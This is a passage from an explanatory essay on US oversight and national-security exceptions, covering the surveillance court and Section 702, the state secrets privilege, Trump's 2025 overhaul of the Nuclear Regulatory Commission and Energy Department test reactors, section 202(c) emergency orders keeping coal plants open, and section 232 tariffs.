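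The surveillance court's approval of the telephone programme shows how much can go wrong with one-sided hearings. Kenny (2014), citing the board's report, noted that the court had been issuing orders to telephone companies since May 2006 but did not explain in an opinion why the programme was lawful until August 2013, after Snowden's leak. By then, at least 15 of its judges had accepted a legal theory that the board's majority, and later the federal appeals court in New York, rejected.

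The House and Senate intelligence committees have the advantage that their members are elected rather than chosen by the president. The law requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed", and members can see secrets without a clearance because of their office. They also influence the intelligence agencies' budgets. But they depend on the executive to declassify what they learn, as a dispute in 2026 showed.

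On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court ruled on filters that let analysts narrow search results to a particular American's messages. According to press reports, it found that their use amounted to a search of that person and ordered the government to rebuild the filters, but approved another year of collection. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, asked the government to publish the ruling by 15 May. It did not, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The law then gave the government until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but by late October it had done neither. Ron Wyden, another senator on the committee, could only warn colleagues in general terms of "major compliance problems". In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless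 FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. In November the privacy group EPIC sued for the ruling.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, after the House refused a short extension, but collection continued because the court's March order allowed it until March 2027.

### The state secrets privilege

People who think a secret programme has harmed them can also sue, but the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the case of the widows who never saw the Air Force's accident report. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose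 secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but the judge may uphold it without reading the document. Once the judge upholds the claim, the other side cannot overcome it by showing how much they need the evidence.

In *Reynolds* the government won only the right to withhold documents, and the widows could have gone on with other evidence. Later courts have ended whole lawsuits because the plaintiff could not prove the case without the secret evidence, because the defendant needed it for a valid defence, or because the secrets were so bound up with the dispute that any trial would risk revealing them. In 2010 a federal appeals court in California relied on the third reason when it voted six to five to dismiss a suit by men who said the CIA had flown them abroad for torture. They were suing a private company that had allegedly helped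 to plan the flights, and the case ended before the company had answered the complaint.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over Section 702 collection from the internet's main cables. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Virginia, which drew on the board's public report to describe the programme, accepted that Wikimedia had enough evidence for a trial on whether the NSA was copying its communications. But a divided panel held that the state secrets privilege required dismissal, because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing how the collection worked. In 2022, in a case about FBI surveillance of Muslims in California, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets judges examine some secret evidence in private, does not displace that privilege. The Court declined to hear Wikimedia's case in 2023.

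The state secrets privilege applies only in court, so it does not stop the board's members from reading files that a plaintiff cannot get. For someone in Wikimedia's position, a cleared board may be the only independent body outside Congress that can investigate the complaint. The telephone records case got further because the government had admitted that the programme existed, and the appeals judges could decide whether the statute allowed it without seeing more secret information.

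## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025 to 2026

Companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor. Leaving the Commission without a quorum would therefore hold up new reactors, whereas surveillance continued after the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum. President Trump wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, so he needed a Commission that could still act and would act faster. From February 2025 he put its rules under White House review, ordered it to rewrite them, and dismissed one of its five members. He also had the Energy Department approve test reactors that the Commission had not licensed.

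### Why Congress separated the regulator from the promoter

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe. By the early 1970s, many critics thought the agency was too lenient. Its officials had spent years urging utilities to buy reactors, which gave them reason to go easy on the designs. When Congress broke up the agency in 1974, it gave safety regulation to the NRC, and research and promotion to a separate agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Camacho (2026) explains in *How the NRC lost its independence*, an E&E News investigation, that the aim was to avoid a conflict of interest between promoting nuclear power and protecting the public.

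Congress let contractors run experimental reactors for the government without an NRC licence, but it required one for government demonstration reactors whose purpose was to show that a design was suitable for commercial use. Trump's 2025 order on test reactors depends on this distinction.

### White House review of the Commission's rules

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), an order on independent agencies. These agencies must now send every significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews regulations, before publishing even a draft. The budget director sets performance standards for the agencies' heads and may, where the law allows, bar the agencies from spending money on particular activities. On questions of law, the opinions of the president and the attorney general bind every employee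 of the executive branch.

Trump defended the order on constitutional grounds, writing that officials with executive power must answer to the president because voters elect him. He did not mention national security. He exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, which Truman had tried to control in 1951 for the sake of national defence.

Before the order, a majority of the commissioners decided what went into a rule, subject to review by the courts. The Commission told Camacho that the president now decides if it and the White House reviewers cannot agree on a draft. The public sees the draft only after the dispute is over. Steve Burns, who chaired the Commission under President Obama, said this had made the Commission's work less transparent. A person familiar with the reviews told Camacho that the White House office wanted "no daylight" between itself and the Commission.

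White House review has also caused delay. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule that would regulate fusion machines differently from ordinary reactors. The draft went to the White House in July and was still there the following February. Judi Greenwald, head of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, complained that the administration was adding its own hurdles while giving experts and industry less time to comment.

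### The nuclear orders of May 2025

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025, and three of them changed how the government judges reactor safety or who does it. The most important for the Commission was Executive Order 14300, in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Its main instructions were these:

- The Commission must decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. Only a failure by the applicant can stop the clock.
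- It must rewrite its regulations and guidance, with proposals ready in nine months and final rules in 18, by 23 November 2026.
- It must reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm, and the rule that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable".
- It must create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested, and examine only the risks that come with their new use.
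- It must reorganise and cut staff in consultation with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office. However, it may add staff for licensing new reactors.
- It must reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its panel of outside safety experts, to the minimum that the law requires.

Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), concerns reactors for the government's own use. Trump wrote that AI computing at military bases and national laboratories needs power that an enemy or a grid failure cannot interrupt. The Army must have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028 and will regulate it itself. The energy secretary must approve privately funded reactors on Energy Department land to power AI and other security needs, and aim to have the first running within 30 months.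 The secretary must also begin designating AI data centres that work with the department's sites as "critical defense facilities", a category in federal electricity law.

Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), deals with test reactors and is discussed below.

| Measure | Order | Main reason Trump gave |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of rules | 14215 | Officials must answer to an elected president |
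| Licensing deadlines, fee caps, reorganisation | 14300 | Delay and cost |
| New radiation limits | 14300 | Flawed science and excessive caution |
| Army reactors on bases | 14299 | National security |
| Private reactors on Energy Department land | 14299 | National security and power for AI |
| Test reactors under the Energy Department | 14301 | Research, past delay and a declared energy emergency |

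The security claim is strongest in the orders that bypass the Commission. In the order that changes the Commission itself, Trump called abundant energy a "vital national- and economic-security interest" and mentioned AI's need for power, but the instructions mostly address complaints about delay and cost. He wrote that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but that the Commission had since authorised only a fraction of that number, just two of which were in commercial operation.

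These figures do not show that licensing was the main obstacle. By Trump's own account, the Commission approved more reactors than the two that companies finished, so something else must have stopped the rest. Camacho reported that safety advocates blame competition from cheap natural gas, a lack of finance and other factors outside the Commission's control. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, called the overhaul an experiment that would test whether regulation or these other factors had held nuclear power back.

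Executive Order 14300 brings national security into ordinary licensing. When the Commission regulates reactors, it must weigh the benefits of nuclear power to "our economic and national security" alongside safety, health and the environment. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so the Commission must still make the safety findings its statutes require. But in a close case, commissioners now have a presidential instruction to count the security benefit in an applicant's favour.

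Trump cited no secret evidence for any of this. Outsiders can check how often a base loses power or how much electricity a data centre needs, which they could not do with the claims about a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The argument is weaker when it moves from the need for reliable power to letting the Army judge the safety of its own reactors. Defenders can point to the Navy, which has run reactors without NRC licences for decades with a good safety record, but the Navy built a large and strict technical staff to do it.

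### Hanson's dismissal and the new majority

On Friday 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, to say it had terminated his position. He saw the message on Monday and announced his dismissal on LinkedIn, calling it illegal. He had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the for-cause removal clause in the Commission's statute would probably not protect a commissioner today.

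Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, had long wanted the Commission to relax standards she considered excessive, but she resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Three people told Camacho about a White House meeting at which Trump's personnel director, Sergio Gor, made it clear to her that the energy secretary was in charge. Two people close to the events said she resented not becoming chair and left either in protest or because she expected Trump to fire her.

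For most of the second half of 2025 the Commission had only three members, the minimum for a vote, and after Caputo left, two of the three were Democrats. If Trump had dismissed one of them, the Commission could not have issued a licence. In December the Senate confirmed two Republicans, Ho Nieh and Doug Weaver, bringing the Commission back to five members. In January 2026 Trump made Nieh chairman in place of David Wright, another Republican, who remained a commissioner.

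The Energy Department, whose job is to promote nuclear technology, also gained influence inside the Commission. Seth Cohen, an Energy Department legal adviser, sits with the Commission's two most senior staff officials on a steering committee that proposes changes to the regulations. Three officials told Camacho that the Commission now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. Two Energy Department officials told him that Adam Blake, who leads the DOGE team at the Commission, has not told commissioners how to vote on particular matters.

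The clearest dispute is over what Cohen said at a meeting in June 2025. Wright, then the chairman, told senators that Cohen had said the Commission would in effect "rubber-stamp" what the Energy and Defense Departments approved, and that he had replied that the Commission did not rubber-stamp anything. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, who was proposing that staff of both agencies review a design at the same time. The guidance that the Commission's staff issued in January 2026 is closer to the second account. It lets the staff observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and give feedback on safety. Burns called it a "good thing".

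### The rewrite and its deadline

In a May 2026 statement marking the first anniversary of Executive Order 14300, the NRC (2026) reported that it had finished five of the 27 rulemakings planned to implement the order and published proposals for seven more. The other 15 proposals were still unpublished three months after the order's deadline.

In September Nieh told Murphy that some final rules would appear around the end of the year and others "deeper into next calendar year" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). On that schedule, the Commission would miss the 23 November 2026 deadline for many of the rules. The order gives nobody a right to sue over a missed deadline, so only Trump can enforce the deadline.

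| Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| New licensing framework for advanced reactors | Final, March 2026 |
| Microreactors, small plants that factories can build in quantity | Proposed, May 2026 |
| Reactor licensing as a whole | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed by September 2026 |
| Designs the Energy or Defense Department has authorised | Final, October 2026 |
| Hearings on disputed applications | Final, November 2026 |
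| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Final, November 2026, but not yet in effect |

The July proposal on reactor licensing runs to 553 pages, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*, and covers how companies site, license, build, modify and dismantle a plant. Much of the rewrite therefore depends on a rule that was still a proposal four months before the deadline.

Public comments changed some of the rules. Neighbours, states and other groups can challenge an application at a hearing. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reported that the Commission dropped proposals to limit which non-lawyers could represent challengers and to make challengers argue the substance of a complaint before judges had accepted it for a hearing. The Commission kept the deadlines. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) described three tracks of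 18, 12 and six months, depending on the application's complexity. Hearings will also begin soon after judges admit a complaint, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. This will save time, but challengers may have to make their case before they can read the staff's full analysis.

The rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards matters more than its small cost savings suggest. A 1957 law created the committee to give the regulator an outside opinion on reactor safety. Under the new rule, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues. It will no longer automatically review licence renewal applications, examine the Commission's safety research every three years, or recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The Commission will also exclude threat assessment and physical security from the committee's reviews. The Vanguard USA's *NRC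 Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, spoke in favour of the rule. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the Commission receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

The Commission can still ask the committee for a particular study. But an expert body that needs permission to study a subject is less likely to find a problem its parent agency has overlooked. In 1952 the General Advisory Committee described the same dependence on the Atomic Energy Commission.

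### Reactors without a Commission licence

Executive Order 14301 bypasses the Commission by relying on a section of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2140, that exempts facilities run "under contract with and for the account of" the government from Commission licensing. The same section exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military use, which helps the Army. The main obstacle for the Energy Department is a 1974 rule, at 42 U.S.C. 5842, which requires a licence for any reactor meant to show that its design is suitable for commercial use.

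Trump issued a formal finding that advanced reactors under the Department of Energy's control are for research as long as they do not sell electricity. He reasoned that the country has built so few of them that testing is meant to establish whether the technology works at all. He then told the energy secretary to set up a pilot programme outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026.

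The finding is plausible for a reactor that tests a new coolant or fuel on a small scale, but harder to defend for some of the companies in the programme. Last Energy is building its test reactor in Texas around the same full-size core as its commercial design. According to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026), the department itself describes the programme as a way to fast-track commercial licensing. The companies pay all the costs of designing, building, running and dismantling their reactors, so it is odd to say that they operate for the government's account. The government can answer that its contracts give it control, and that a company may learn something useful for a later product from genuine research.

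The Commission cannot easily make these objections. The February order binds its staff to the president's interpretation of the law, and in this case he has put his interpretation in an order. The Commission's lawyers could not tell a court that the reactors need a Commission licence unless the president or attorney general allowed it.

Inside the Energy Department, the order also recreates the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974. For each application, the secretary must set up a team that includes everyone in the department with the power to approve or oppose it. The team must help the applicant move through the process quickly, and its members report directly to the secretary. Companies still have to submit a safety analysis and pass a readiness review before they can start up their reactors. In October 2026, Last Energy was still waiting for its review.

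Five reactors had started a chain reaction under the department's authority by August 2026. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) gives dates for four:

- Antares started Mark-0 at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June.
- Valar Atomics started Ward 250 at a state research site in Utah on 18 June.
- Deployable Energy started Unity at Idaho National Laboratory on 30 June.
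- Aalo Atomics started its test reactor there at 12.20 a.m. on 4 July.

Oklo's reactor near Lockhart, Texas, followed in August. It was the pilot programme's first reactor on private land. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) reported in November that the Department of Energy had cleared the reactor for research, testing and training.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the department had been asked for three reactors and had delivered four. One of the four, Unity, came through a different programme, so three pilot reactors met the deadline. Trump had described the pilot programme as one for reactors outside the national laboratories, but only one of the three, Valar's, was outside them. Even so, companies had built and started several new kinds of reactor within fourteen months of the order, which few people in the industry had thought possible.

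A reactor becomes critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which can happen while it produces almost no heat. The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, and the Mark-0 and Unity tests were also at zero power. Valar seems to have gone further. *The Race to Criticality*, in the newsletter genathekernel (2026), reports that Valar began raising power on 23 June and used the reactor to power an Nvidia chip on 1 July.

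The Army has moved more slowly. In August 2026 it awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies for microreactors on its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. In October it was still considering a site for three of the reactors at Fort Benning, Georgia.

### From a government test to a commercial licence

The Commission's loss of control would be limited if test reactors stayed on government sites, but the companies want to sell the designs. A rule the Commission finished in October 2026 lets an applicant for a commercial licence cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy or Defense Department as evidence that the design's safety features work. Staff guidance on doing this took effect on 23 November, the day the 18 months ran out, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

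Trump had told the Commission to look only at new risks and not to revisit those that the departments had dealt with. The rule does not go that far, as it requires applicants to explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and to account for any change in design, site or hazards. After receiving comments about weaker standards, the NRC added a passage confirming that applicants must still meet every existing requirement.

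Opponents, including the Oregon Department of Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, were not fully reassured. They objected that the departments and a civilian regulator accept different levels of risk, and that secrecy rules may cover some of the data, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. If evidence from a military reactor is classified, neighbours who challenge a commercial plant of the same design might not be allowed to see part of the case for its safety.

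On 11 November 2026 the House passed, by voice vote, a bill that would make the Energy Department disclose more about its reactor authorisations (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). The bill still needed Senate approval. The House had also just passed a bill to write the narrower role of the Commission's safety committee into law.

### Speed and independence

The Commission's case for the overhaul starts with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which both parties supported and which told the Commission to regulate in a way that is "efficient" and does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear power. *Executive Orders Go Big on Nuclear*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, welcomed Trump's orders as a way to get more plants running quickly and cited the 2024 law as evidence of wide support. Nieh calls Executive Order 14300 the "catalyst" for what followed.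 In the year after the order, the Commission issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. It also approved the first restart of a plant that was already being dismantled, at Palisades in Michigan, and renewed the licences of 18 reactors. The Robinson plant's renewal was the fastest ever, taking less than 12 months.

The order was not the only reason the Commission sped up. The TerraPower and Palisades reviews had begun before Trump signed it, and an earlier law had required the new framework for advanced reactors, which the Commission finished almost two years early. Greenwald thinks the administration took office believing the Commission was the problem and had to learn that it was already getting faster.

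Allison Macfarlane, who also chaired the Commission under Obama, told Camacho that an agency is not independent when the White House and other agencies tell it how to do its business. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, reported that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the Commission. Nieh rejected this in his interview with Murphy, saying that the Commission follows the administration's general policies like any executive agency, but "we make and we own our regulatory decisions".

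Nieh's answer is more convincing for licences than for rules. The February order does not ordinarily send the decision on a single reactor to the White House, and there is some evidence that the staff still hold applicants up. The Commission had promised Orano, a French company, a fast review of its uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee, to finish by April 2027. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026) reported that the Commission moved the date to June in October 2026, because Orano had answered only about half of the staff's questions and the staff had found a "high-impact" problem with its structural design criteria. The delay is short for a plant that will not open until 2031, but the staff did slow a project that the administration wanted. On rules, however, the Commission itself says that the president has the final decision, and commissioners know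 that he fired Hanson.

The ADVANCE Act supports only part of what Trump did. The passage he quoted requires the Commission to work faster and to recognise the benefits of nuclear power, but not to clear its rules with the White House or accept direction from the Energy Department. A president could have set deadlines and still let the commissioners decide what a safe reactor requires.

### What is known about safety so far

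There is no evidence yet that the overhaul has made American reactors more dangerous, but it is too early to expect much evidence either way. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little. Most of the new rules have only just taken effect or are still proposals, and the new hearing schedules apply only to cases that open on or after 3 December 2026.

The test reactors have provided little evidence about safety so far. A core at zero power builds up few of the radioactive materials that make an accident dangerous, so the early tests carried a low risk, but they also did not put the cooling and safety systems under strain. That will happen as companies raise the power. Most of the public information about these reactors comes from the companies and from the department that wants them to succeed.

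Looser radiation limits would be even harder to judge by results. Under the linear no-threshold model, a small extra dose causes a small extra risk of cancer. At the doses in question, any additional cancers would be too few to pick out from the many that occur anyway, so if the limits are too loose, people may not find out for decades. Critics of the model can say that nobody has shown harm, but its defenders can reply that nobody should expect to detect it. In January 2026 Chris Wright dropped the Energy Department's own rule of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable, partly to advance the department's talks with the Commission about relaxing its limits.

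Staff losses are an earlier warning sign. The Commission lost more than 10 per cent of its employees in the year after Trump took office. About a third of them took buyouts, and the others resigned or were fired. Commissioner Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House's budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more posts while applications are rising. Meeting an 18-month deadline for a review does not by itself show whether the staff have become more efficient or are asking fewer questions.

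Burns expects to learn most from how the Commission handles reactor designs that the Energy Department or the military has already approved. The Commission could ask hard questions, require changes or refuse a licence. Aalo will be an early case, since it plans to sell power plants to data centres and its test reactor uses the same full-scale core components as the commercial version.

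## Emergency orders that go around regulators

On 23 May 2025, the day President Trump signed his four nuclear orders, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open, eight days before its owner planned to close it. Wright used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an emergency power that earlier secretaries had used mostly for storms and heatwaves. He did not need a vote of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent five-member body that regulates the wholesale electricity trade. In Trump's first term, FERC had rejected an energy secretary's request to help coal and nuclear plants.

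### FERC's refusal in January 2018

Rick Perry, Trump's first energy secretary, sent FERC a proposed rule on 29 September 2017. He wanted regional power markets to pay more to plants that could keep 90 days of fuel on site. Reed Smith's *FERC rejects DOE grid resiliency proposal and institutes new proceeding* (2018) observed that this condition tended to favour coal. Nuclear plants could meet it too, but gas plants mostly burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, and wind and solar plants have none to store. Perry argued that stored fuel made the grid more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from a shock such as a severe winter.

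He had to ask because FERC, although officially part of the Energy Department, is an independent agency, according to Power Magazine. He used section 403(a) of the law that created the department, according to *FERC Rejects DOE Proposal, Initiates Fact-Finding on Grid Resilience* (Smith, Moeller and Keppeler, 2018). That section lets the secretary propose a rule and set a deadline for an answer, but the commissioners decide.

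On 8 January 2018 all five FERC commissioners, four of them Trump's nominees, voted to end the proceeding. They found that the proposal did not meet "clear and fundamental legal requirements", according to Husch Blackwell's *FERC Rejects DOE Proposal for Special Compensation for Coal and Nuclear Generators* (2018). FERC may replace an existing rate only after finding it unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and the grid operators' comments had not shown that the grid was in danger.

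The commissioners did not dismiss the security concern. FERC (2018) called affordable and reliable electricity vital to "economic and national security" and ordered the grid operators to supply information for a new inquiry into resilience. Neil Chatterjee, a Republican commissioner, would have preferred to take an interim step immediately (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Terminates DOE NOPR Proceeding*, 2018). But Perry had offered no secret evidence that the commissioners had to take on trust, and the grid operators could tell them in public whether they saw the same danger.

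That June Trump told Perry to take immediate steps to stop such plants from closing. A leaked administration draft proposed using section 202(c) and the Defense Production Act to make grid operators buy the plants' power for two years. The administration never carried out the plan, which would not have needed a vote at FERC.

### Section 202(c) and the Campbell plant

Congress gave the section 202(c) power to the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, in 1935. When it created the Energy Department in 1977, it divided the commission's work and gave this power, and the finding it requires, to the energy secretary, a single political appointee.

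The energy secretary may order companies to generate or deliver electricity when he determines there is an emergency. Under the statute, the cause may be a sudden increase in demand; a shortage of electricity, generating or transmission facilities, fuel or water; or "other causes". He may act on his own initiative, without notice or a hearing, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. An order that conflicts with an environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but he can renew it as often as he thinks necessary. A company that obeys such an order is not liable for violating the environmental law, even if a court later sets the order aside. National Law Review counted 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, all in response to short crises, and 61 in the last two years. More than 40 orders and renewals since May 2025 were meant to delay plant closures, according to Benesch's *D.C.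 Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

Wright's first such order concerned the J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, which can generate 1,420 megawatts. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years planning to replace it with a mix of new and expanded sources. The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved the plan after a year-long contested case with dozens of parties. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states, also approved it. Public Citizen pointed out in its *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025) that none of the three had asked for Wright's order. The Organization of MISO States, the regional association of state regulators, also asked the department to reconsider.

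Wright relied on two public documents as evidence of an emergency. One was a summer forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. It rated the MISO region at elevated risk in extreme conditions but found "adequate anticipated resources" for normal peak demand. The other was the result of MISO's auction for future generating capacity, which showed "sufficient capacity" in every zone. The department also predicted that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years and stressed rising demand, including from data centres.

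Trump had already told Energy Secretary Chris Wright in April 2025 to use section 202(c) and other laws to keep critical plants running in regions at risk, and to stop plants of more than 50 megawatts from leaving the grid. Wright was therefore looking for emergencies to fit a general instruction. He has since used emergency orders to keep seven fossil-fuel plants open, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*. Five of them are the coal plants listed in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

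Wright's best argument is that a closed plant cannot help in a crisis, because its workers leave, its permits lapse, and nobody can restart it when a storm arrives. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Energy Department was citing a report by FERC and the reliability corporation on the previous winter's Arctic cold. Wright said that keeping such plants available had prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives". Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid* reports that a department spokesperson put the number of lives saved in the hundreds but offered no evidence. To support the claim, the department would have to show that the plants' output was needed on particular days and that replacement sources could not have supplied it.

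Consumers Energy reported that the orders to keep its Campbell coal plant running had cost it $259 million by the end of June 2026, after subtracting $239 million from power sales. Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the company had spent more than $300 million by November. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that has challenged all the coal orders, estimated the cost for all seven plants at over $547 million.

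Wright did not pay for any of this from his budget. Consumers Energy asked FERC to spread Campbell's costs over part of the MISO region, and the commissioners agreed in FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025). Customers in Michigan and ten other states are likely to pay. In 2018 the commissioners had refused to make customers pay extra for coal plants, but in 2025 they only had to decide how to divide costs that the secretary had created. They kept some control over the amount. In late 2026 parties were still arguing over how much the company could recover, and on 1 October FERC rejected a cost plan for Centralia, a coal plant in Washington state.

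### The court ruling and the seventh order

In July 2025, Michigan, Minnesota, Illinois and a group of environmental organisations asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the first Campbell order. They first had to ask the department to reconsider it. The statute requires objectors to apply to "the Commission", which the department, in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), interpreted to mean itself.

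At the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer argued that it was up to the secretary to decide whether an energy emergency existed and how to respond, according to S&P Global. He added that the secretary did not have to wait for a blackout. Benjamin Chagnon, for the environmental groups, replied that a driver approaching a red light uses the ordinary brake before the emergency brake, Inside Climate News reported.

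Three D.C. Circuit judges ruled unanimously against the Department of Energy (DOE) on 11 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) defines an emergency as a risk to the grid that requires an immediate response "by DOE in particular", rather than by the states. The department had described possible summer shortfalls without saying how severe or likely they were, or when and where they might happen. Its five-year forecast was even further from an emergency, because states and grid operators deal with such problems in their normal planning.

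The case depended on how to read the list of causes. "A shortage of facilities" can develop over years, which supports the department's reading. The judges pointed instead to the structure of the Act. An earlier subsection directs FERC to promote voluntary cooperation between power systems, and another lets it order a company to supply power if a state regulator or a utility asks. Those limits would be pointless if the secretary could declare any long-term shortage an emergency. The department had also written in 1981, when it defined an emergency, that the emergency power was no substitute for prudent planning by utilities. The court warned that the department's interpretation "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

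The judges asked whether the situation described in the department's own documents fitted the word Congress had used. They could do this without contradicting an intelligence assessment or guessing at an enemy's plans. As in *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, they ruled on what Congress had allowed.

The ruling has not closed the plant. The order it struck down had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the ruling, and challenges to later orders were still pending. On 26 October 2026 the department asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the department, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. On 13 November, before the judges had answered, Wright issued a seventh order for Campbell. It runs to 12 February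 2027, by which time the plant will have stayed open for about 630 days under emergency orders.

The court refused to reconsider on 4 December (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The government had until early March 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If it complies with the ruling, it can still issue short orders during real storms. If it does not, the challengers may not get a ruling on an order before it expires, because each order lasts 90 days and the first lawsuit took almost 14 months to decide.

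### Other statutes with a security exception

Section 202(c) is one of several laws that let an official act without the expert judgement that would normally come first. These laws differ in who makes the finding and how hard it is to undo.

| Law | Whose judgement it avoids | Who makes the finding | Who can review it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | State utility regulators, grid operators and FERC | Energy secretary | Federal appeals courts, after a request to the department | After 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law; renewable without limit |
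| Trade Expansion Act, section 232 | International Trade Commission | President, after a report from the commerce secretary | Courts, for clear legal errors only | No fixed end |
| Endangered Species Act, national-security exemption | Government biologists and the Endangered Species Committee | Defense secretary | Federal appeals courts, with no stated test for the finding | No fixed end |
| Defense Production Act | Whichever regulator would otherwise decide | President, or a department acting for him | Courts, if someone harmed by an order sues | No fixed end for orders; most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it |

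**Section 232 tariffs.** An industry that wants protection from fairly traded imports normally applies to the International Trade Commission, an independent body with six members, no more than three from one party. The commissioners must find that imports are a substantial cause of serious injury before the president can impose tariffs, which last up to four years and can be extended to a total of eight. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 instead lets the president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. The commerce secretary investigates, consults the defense secretary and reports within 270 days, and the president decides.

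In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed steel tariffs after the trade commissioners had found that imports were injuring the domestic industry, and he lifted them after 21 months. Trump imposed his in 2018 under section 232, a national-security provision, and they were still in force in 2026 at twice the original rate. Jim Mattis, then his defense secretary, had written that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American steel output. But the statute tells officials to consider the general health of the economy as part of national security, so a finding that imports threaten national security does not depend on military demand. Courts have repeatedly upheld the tariffs, and in 2021 an appeals court allowed Trump's increase in the rate on Turkish steel, although he had made it after the statutory deadlines for acting.

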